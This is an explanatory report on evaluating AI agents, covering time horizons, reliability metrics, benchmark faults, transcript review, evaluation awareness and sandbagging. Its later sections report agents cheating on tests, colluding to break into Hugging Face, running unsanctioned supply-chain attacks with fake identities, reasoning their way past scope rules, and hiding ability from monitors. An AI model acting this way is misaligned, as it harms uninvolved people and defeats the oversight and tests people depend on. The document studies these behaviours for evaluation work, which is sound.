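AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, involves a 20-hour attack on a company network in 32 steps. The attacker has to use what it learned or gained in earlier steps, so the range tests both an agent's separate skills and its ability to sustain an attack.

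Completion rates on a 32-step attack can rise suddenly when an agent becomes slightly more reliable at each step. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step and cannot recover from a failure. It will finish all 32 steps in 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. If its chance at each step rises to 98%, it will finish all of them in about 52% of attempts. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their numbers would differ. Testers should report the average number of steps completed along with the share of complete attacks. Otherwise, an agent that regularly stops one step from the end will look the same as one that fails at the start.

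A successful attack on this range does not show that a model has a 20-hour horizon, because a horizon summarises performance on many tasks and the range is a single task that may happen to suit the model. Success is better evidence about whether the model can carry out this kind of attack, although the result would still need checking on a network with active defenders.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

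Marcus considers human time the wrong measure of difficulty for AI. For example, people can pick out the letter "r" in "strawberry" in seconds, but language models have struggled with it. Other tasks may take a person hours only because they involve a lot of typing or looking things up, which a model does quickly.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR suggests that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to carry out many steps in sequence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, although the relationship is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. But these findings come from tasks METR chose, and human time could be a much worse guide in fields where difficulty has little to do with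 the number of steps. METR also excludes long tasks that people could divide up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

The human times are uncertain. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample of people timed was very small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also thinks its times are probably too long, because these people lacked the background knowledge an employee would have on a familiar project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

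ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on the human times. METR averages only the successful attempts, although an attempt abandoned after ten hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend without making it steeper.

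The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the published figure would understate the growth in horizons. METR could settle this by releasing data on who attempted which task.

### The choice of tasks and the 50% bar

METR's tasks come from a narrow range of work. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other activities, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A government that wants to know how well AI systems do legal or medical work would therefore have to time people on tasks from those fields.

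A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, and extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If correct answers were scored as wrong on even 2% of the tasks, no model could reach 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success rates.

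This is a good defence of the 50% horizon as a measure of progress, but does not help an employer who needs to know which tasks an agent can do without supervision. For that purpose, the whole curve is more useful than either horizon, and the employer would want plenty of tests on short tasks.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, they do not involve working with other agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

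Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons with data from AI companies' own work. After allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, he estimates that agents can do real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, at an 80% success rate. An estimate based on METR's scale would be 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of the gap comes from the definition of human time, because an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three to be explained by other causes, such as the messiness of the work.

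Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmark trend. This claim depends heavily on the success rate used to measure progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with three and six hours as the typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 55 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, but an 80% horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 17. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curves to tasks much shorter than those measured, but they suggest that agents improved much more at completing long tasks than at completing short ones reliably.

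Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

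## Agent runs, their reliability and their transcripts

To measure a time horizon, testers score each run as a success or failure. An agent may take hundreds of steps in a run, and a tester who looks only at the outcome can miss a lucky guess, a broken tool or a harmful action.

### What changes when a model acts

An agent changes the environment it works in, unlike a model that only answers questions. In τ-Bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database, reads the airline's policy and changes or cancels flights. If it misreads a booking early on, it may later change the wrong flight.

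The tester then has to check the final state of the environment, because an agent can report that it changed a flight without doing so. The check should confirm that the right booking changed and that nothing else did. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a grader should accept every final state that a correct solution could produce. Test designers cannot always foresee these states. In a flight-booking task described in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved the customer's problem through a loophole it found in the policy, but failed the test.

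### Success on every attempt

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, argues that average accuracy is not enough to judge an agent. Two agents might each succeed in 90% of attempts across ten kinds of customer request, but one always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every kind. A company could use the first agent and send the tenth kind of request to its staff, but it could not predict when the second agent would fail.

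If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all succeed is *pᵏ*. An agent with a 90% success rate has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding on all of ten attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | All 5 succeed | All 10 succeed | All 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
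| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task, whereas pass@k requires only one success. With *c* successes in *n* trials of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five trials, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 60%.

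The Princeton researchers conclude that an agent with 90% accuracy may suit work that a person checks, but not work that it does alone. Even when a person checks the work, the agent saves little time if finding its mistakes takes as long as doing the job.

### Measuring four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, provides a fuller set of measures. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines 12 metrics for them.

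| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, changes of data format, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

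For outcome consistency, they gave each task a score of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. It also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 by chance with five runs per task.

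Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing and other assistant work, and 26 airline tasks from τ-Bench, and ran each task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-Bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

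Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did, although on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-Bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The researchers left safety out of the overall average because a high average could hide a rare disaster.

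The flat trend in overall reliability partly reflects the choice of metrics. Most models already scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and format changes, so those scores had little room to rise. An agent's consistency score depends partly on whether it takes the same steps each time, which matters to an auditor but not to most users. The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. The finding that agents often fail to repeat their successes does not depend on how the researchers combined the metrics, and any tester can check it by running each task several times.

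### Faults in agent benchmarks

Agent tests have more parts that can go wrong than question-and-answer tests. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should pass a run only if the agent completed the task. They applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven broke the first requirement, seven broke the second, and all ten had weaknesses in how their makers reported results.

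The table shows the size of some of the errors they found, including one in CVE-Bench, an eleventh benchmark that they helped to repair.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | up to +38 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can replace the tests | up to +100 |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | +32.5 |
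| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | +31 |
| WebArena (use of websites) | The graders accept irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | +1.4 to +5.2 |
| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | −28 |

The τ-Bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could score without doing the work, so an agent that tries to do the work may get a much more accurate score. The KernelBench and OSWorld errors are more worrying because they come from checking the work of real agents that were not trying to exploit a fault.

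Some of these faults are easy to find. A benchmark maker can run an agent that does nothing and another that lists every possible answer, then investigate any task that either passes. A program that solves each task correctly shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct solution. Zhu and colleagues also recommend resetting the environment between tasks, keeping the answers where agents cannot reach them, and avoiding live websites that may change.

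### What reviewers look for in transcripts

Testers have to read what agents did to find faults that a checklist's writers didn't think of. A transcript, also called a log, records the agent's instructions, tool calls and their results, written reasoning where available, and final submission. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend also including the grader's instructions and decision.

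*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations, sets out a procedure for analysing transcripts. Testers first decide what they want to learn, gather the transcripts into a database and read a sample. They then turn their question into specific signs to look for, build an automated scanner to find them, check the scanner against human judgement, and analyse the results statistically.

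Reviewers usually look for problems in the environment before drawing conclusions about the agent. A "command not found" message suggests a missing tool, and a connection error suggests a faulty network. Reviewers also look for refusals, repeated use of a tool that has already failed, and remarks that suggest the agent has recognised a test. They sample the runs most likely to be informative, such as successes with suspiciously few steps and failures close to the token limit. An agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones is also worth checking, since the easy tasks may be broken or the hard ones may have a shortcut.

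Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which agents had scored unexpectedly low. In some transcripts, agents declined a key step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in different ways. The researchers therefore built a scanner in which a language model gives each transcript one of four labels, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model reads the whole transcript because some agents refuse at first and then do the task.

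### Checking an automated scanner

Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes start doing the agent's task instead of grading it, or report things that are not in the transcript. They recommend that the scanner explain its decision and cite the relevant lines, so that a person can check the decision quickly.

People then label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scanner's results. The sample should include every category the scanner uses and some runs that it did not flag, so that testers can find what it misses. Testers calculate precision, the share of flagged runs that contain the behaviour, and recall, the share of runs with the behaviour that the scanner flags.

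Suppose a scanner searches 1,000 runs for cheating and flags 30. Reviewers read all 30 and confirm 15, so precision is 50%. They also read 100 of the 970 unflagged runs and find one case of cheating, which suggests the scanner missed about ten in total. Recall is then about 15/25, or 60%. This recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single transcript.

The purpose of a scan determines which errors matter most. If testers are looking for rare, serious acts such as deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise them to minimise misses, since people can easily dismiss a few false alarms. To estimate how a behaviour affects success, testers need to limit both misses and false alarms. They should do the final check of the scanner on transcripts they did not use to design it, and repeat the check whenever they change its language model. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting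 Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) similarly uses separate development and test sets for scanners that look for problems such as tool failures and access to the answers.

Kirgis and colleagues defend using language models to check other language models against the objection that this only moves the problem. They argue that finding one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that closely reading a few transcripts can be more useful than extra runs. Their defence is persuasive for visible acts, such as opening a file of answers, but weaker for intentions that an agent never writes down. Dubois and colleagues also report that scanners do better with explicit signs of cheating than with subtle ones.

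Long runs are also hard for people to review. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool from AISI that summarises an agent's activities from a transcript and links to the original passages, so reviewers can check the summary.

### How transcript review changes scores

Kirgis and colleagues reviewed 13 models' runs on τ-Bench's 50 airline tasks. They started with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. Two language models judged whether each run deserved to pass, without seeing its recorded result, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

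Researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. After they removed these tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that the models' pass^5 on the 25 faulty tasks was about 1.6%. The score therefore doubled mainly because the researchers removed the half of the test that agents almost never passed consistently. Removing tasks that agents fail could also discard some that are merely hard, but a separate team had already found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. The same benchmark can underrate competent agents on some tasks and pass an agent that does nothing on others.

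The corrected score still did not measure how often an agent breaks company policy under pressure from a customer, which would matter to a shop or airline. The simulated customer applies this pressure in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Transcript review has corrected other scores too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of agent tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On another benchmark, overly strict marking led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

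### Detecting cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test by looking up the answer or fooling the grader. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases that include CAISI's findings that agents found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs and exploited bugs in scoring programs. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, though not necessarily in every run.

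Reviewers need the agent's full instructions to decide what counts as cheating. A web search is legitimate if the tester allowed it, and a real attacker would use one. But if the agent copies the hidden text it was meant to find from a blog, the result gives no evidence that it could break into a system with no published solution.

Testers should then check whether cheating changed the score. If it happened almost entirely in runs that failed anyway, it did not inflate the success rate, though it is still evidence of how the agent behaves. METR found that OpenAI's o3 once tried and failed to find a solution that had leaked into a file's metadata, and a pass-or-fail score would have hidden the attempt. When cheating succeeds, the choice of scoring rule can greatly change the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

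### Containing the agent

An agent that looks for shortcuts may also look outside the test. Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. The sandbox should contain the damage if an agent runs harmful code, but it can still leak information. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity from inside a sandbox.

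Two incidents in July 2026 showed that containment had not kept up with agents' abilities. In the first, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the incident an early example of dangerous capabilities and loss of control making each other worse.

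AISI's *Incident Report* describes the second. AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

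AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Earlier models had not seemed to need an instruction to leave real people alone, so AISI had not included one. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, the activity went unnoticed for three days, until AISI's general security monitoring detected it.

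Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. It was nine out of 43 runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, where their filters would be on. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. Resetting a sandbox between runs cannot remove what an agent has left on the internet.

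After the incident, AISI said it would build finer network controls into its simulated networks and require staff to justify any internet access. It also planned monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that tasks could be solved as intended. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

Tighter controls make these tests less realistic. AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. An agent that can reach only a few approved sites may fail because it lacks a program that any attacker could obtain. Kirgis and colleagues report that supplying missing tools often improves performance by more than 10%. Testers can restore some realism by installing common tools in advance and keeping local copies of manuals. But they cannot easily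 reproduce an open-ended search of the web, and they cannot responsibly let an agent deceive real people, as attackers often do.

Failure in a closed test, where the agent has no internet access, is weaker evidence that a model is harmless than failure in a test with access. Success may be stronger evidence of ability, because the agent could not have copied a published answer. Testers should report the network access they allowed next to each score. Otherwise, a new model tested in a closed sandbox could appear less capable than an older one tested with full internet access.

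## Experiments on behaviour under test and in use

A tester needs to see a model break into a network only once to show that it can. But the tester has to estimate how often the model would attack an uninvolved person's software without being told to, and that rate depends heavily on the situation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given Codex, the company's programming agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulated hacking contests, however, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because ordinary programming work rarely leaves an agent stuck for hours with one tempting way to break the rules.

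Propensity is harder to measure than capability for two other reasons. Serious misbehaviour may be so rare that a few hundred runs contain none. A model may also act differently if it takes the situation for a test, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can make misbehaviour seem either less or more likely than it is. The model may behave well because someone seems to be checking, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

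### Counting remarks about tests

The simplest way to study evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI did this in September 2025. The rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's evaluations.

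These counts are easy to make, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) searched Mythos 5's reasoning for suspicions that a hacking task was an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend). They found them in only 2% of runs. When they asked the model afterwards what the task was for, it identified the task as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of recognition is unclear.

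*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer of each of the six models would rank the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the model may not use the information that the probe finds. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently.

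A fall in the number of remarks about tests would also be hard to interpret, because it might mean only that the model's written reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

### Raising and lowering awareness

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and observe the effect. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with a model they had trained not to scheme, meaning not to take covert actions against its instructions. The training had reduced covert actions but also made the model more aware of its situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced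 such reasoning. At least part of the improvement after training therefore seems to have come from the model recognising tests.

This is stronger evidence than a count of the model's remarks about being tested, because the researchers changed the model's awareness of testing themselves. It still does not give the rate of covert actions in ordinary use, since a test differs from real work in many other ways even when the model does not reason about being tested.

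Another method, activation steering, directly changes the model's internal activity while it runs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, reports that steering can change the signals of awareness. Testers need access to the model's internals to use this method. They also need a comparison in which they disturb the model by a similar amount in an unrelated way, because steering might change behaviour just by making the model perform worse.

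Some evidence points to a small effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour, and a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. The compliance gap is the difference in how readily a model complies depending on whether it seems to be under observation. These findings are consistent with the Apollo result if some models and behaviours are much more sensitive than others. A small average effect across many models would then not rule out a large effect in a particular model being considered for release.

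### The Astra simulations

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test modelled on cases in which agents had misbehaved during evaluations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test works. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software the target uses, instead of attacking the target directly.

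In each run, the model had to solve a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated private network. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the result of every command. The tested model's instructions listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Most runs began with a compaction summary of many failed attempts, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

AISI had a model write 100 scenarios of this kind and ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns. It switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking to see what the tested model would do without them. Language models graded the runs, using instructions that researchers had checked against human judgement.

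A full attack had five stages:

- investigating an outside software project
- developing and testing malicious code
- creating a fake identity
- influencing the person who reviews changes to the project
- trying to deliver the malicious code

Astra reached the delivery stage in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never reached it. These figures leave out runs in which a model did something less serious, such as creating a fake identity. They might have been higher with more time, because many runs ended with the agent stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA.

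AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs that reached the delivery stage fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Much of the original misbehaviour therefore depended on a gap in the rules, although Astra still broke an explicit rule in 8% of runs, which is a high rate.

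Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of its runs on the ten scenarios. The reply was always the same automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human operator might have refused, so Astra might do less harm under close supervision than it did here.

These figures don't measure how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and users would normally have the filters on. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more informative than either rate alone, because both models faced the same kind of scenario under the same conditions.

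Even that comparison has a weakness, which AISI calls simulation awareness. Astra noticed real mistakes in the simulation, such as a bug in a CAPTCHA, and may have attacked more freely because it thought its targets were imaginary. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the increase over Sol, but argue that Astra often attacked when it was unsure whether the target was real, and that the attacks broke the rules of the contest either way. Some of Astra's evidence that it was in a simulation was also wrong. For example, it called a file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint did have 64.

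### Why models stopped, and what they said

Järviniemi and colleagues later ran eight models through the simulations and looked at the reasons the models gave for not completing an attack.

| Model | Runs that reached delivery | Main stated reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
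| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, and when it went no further, it mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome those obstacles. A low propensity score can therefore reflect a lack of skill, so testers should read the transcripts before concluding that a model showed restraint.

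The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is also hard to interpret. They attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but recognised the alignment test much more often, so they may be better behaved in general or only when they recognise a test. Astra's result may instead overstate its misbehaviour, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol.

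AISI also investigated whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had mistaken real people for simulated ones. The researchers started from the point in the transcript of AISI's July incident just before the model submitted malicious code to a real project. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test, then continued the run in a simulation.

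With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm. Asking a model what is right is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

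Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they could not examine the training that might have caused it.

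If they are right, a model that says its target is simulated may be making an excuse for its attack rather than giving the reason for it. AISI therefore advises testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. This is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but the rate of misbehaviour remains uncertain. AISI left Astra out of the experiment because the model recognised simulations too often.

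### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap between test and use directly. Their Evaluation Differential (ED) compares the rate of one behaviour in two settings:

ED = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like ordinary use

The measure depends only on whether the model's behaviour differs between the two settings, not on whether the model is "aware" of anything. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model might be equally honest in both settings but more destructive in one.

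An average score across test-like and ordinary runs is not enough to calculate the ED, which is the difference in how often a model shows a behaviour in the two kinds of run. Suppose half the runs look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model shows the behaviour in every test-like run and never in the others, while a second model shows it in half the runs of each kind. Both average 50%, but their EDs are 100 percentage points and zero. Extra runs would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the two models.

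In another example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer wants to claim that the rate in use is no more than 10%. If other evidence puts the ED at −20 points, the rate in use is 5% − (−20%), or 25%, which is above the 10% limit even though the test result was below it.

If a model behaves differently under test and in use, a test can still show that it is able to do something under the conditions in which this was observed. A claim about how often it does so, such as "the model does this 5% of the time", becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate is below a limit may be false. AISI's results therefore clearly show that Astra can attempt a supply-chain attack unasked, but the 29.2% figure describes only its behaviour in the simulation.

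To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide the ED by the typical spread of scores within the two settings:

normalised ED = ED/(√((σ²_test + σ²_use)/2) + ε)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores in each setting, and ε is a small number that prevents division by almost zero. In the scheming example, the result is about −0.58, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. However, the normalised figure can be misleading for rare behaviour. If a model deletes a user's files in 0.1% of test runs and 1% of real ones, the normalised ED is only about −0.12, which looks negligible even though a serious harm is ten times as common in real use. Testers should report the two rates as well.

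Recreating ordinary use is the hard part of these experiments. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that testers build versions of the tasks that resemble ordinary use, check whether people can tell the two versions apart, and run the same model on both. Testers then remove suspected signs of a test one at a time to see which ones affect behaviour. But a model may notice signs that people miss, and some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests. A developer could also define ordinary use in a way that favours its own model, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to challenge the definition. They applied their method only to published reports, and it still needs to be tried with new measurements.

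### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test might also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its capability score would then depend on propensity, and a dangerous model could appear harmless.

In December 2025, AISI said it had found no spontaneous sandbagging in its testing runs, meaning no case in which a model underperformed without being prompted or trained to do so. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's report that month made the broader claim that none of the models tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That broader claim no longer holds after the July incident. The sandbagging claim may still hold, since there is no announcement of a spontaneous case in AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026.

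OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform undetected. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so, but it makes the absence of known cases weaker evidence that there are none.

AISI has tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding an ability and another team tries to identify those that are. The organisers know which models these are, so they can count the mistakes. The main weakness is that a model trained to underperform for the game may be easier or harder to catch than one that began underperforming on its own.

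Without such a game, testers can look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy items but solves harder ones of the same kind. They can also fine-tune the model on a few correct answers. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already, though a model that had merely struggled with the test's format could show the same jump.

### What a clean record can show

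Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. For an agent that carries out a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million failure-free runs.

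The runs also have to be independent. If a tester runs 100 scenarios five times each and sees no failures, the formula appears to give a bound of 0.6%. But if all five runs of a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the 500 runs provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3%. Both bounds apply only to situations like those in the test.

Evaluation awareness weakens the bound further. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does, only 30 of 300 clean runs show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The bound for those situations is therefore about 10%, rather than 1%. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. The tester usually cannot calculate the right figure because, as with Mythos 5, different ways of measuring recognition give very different results.

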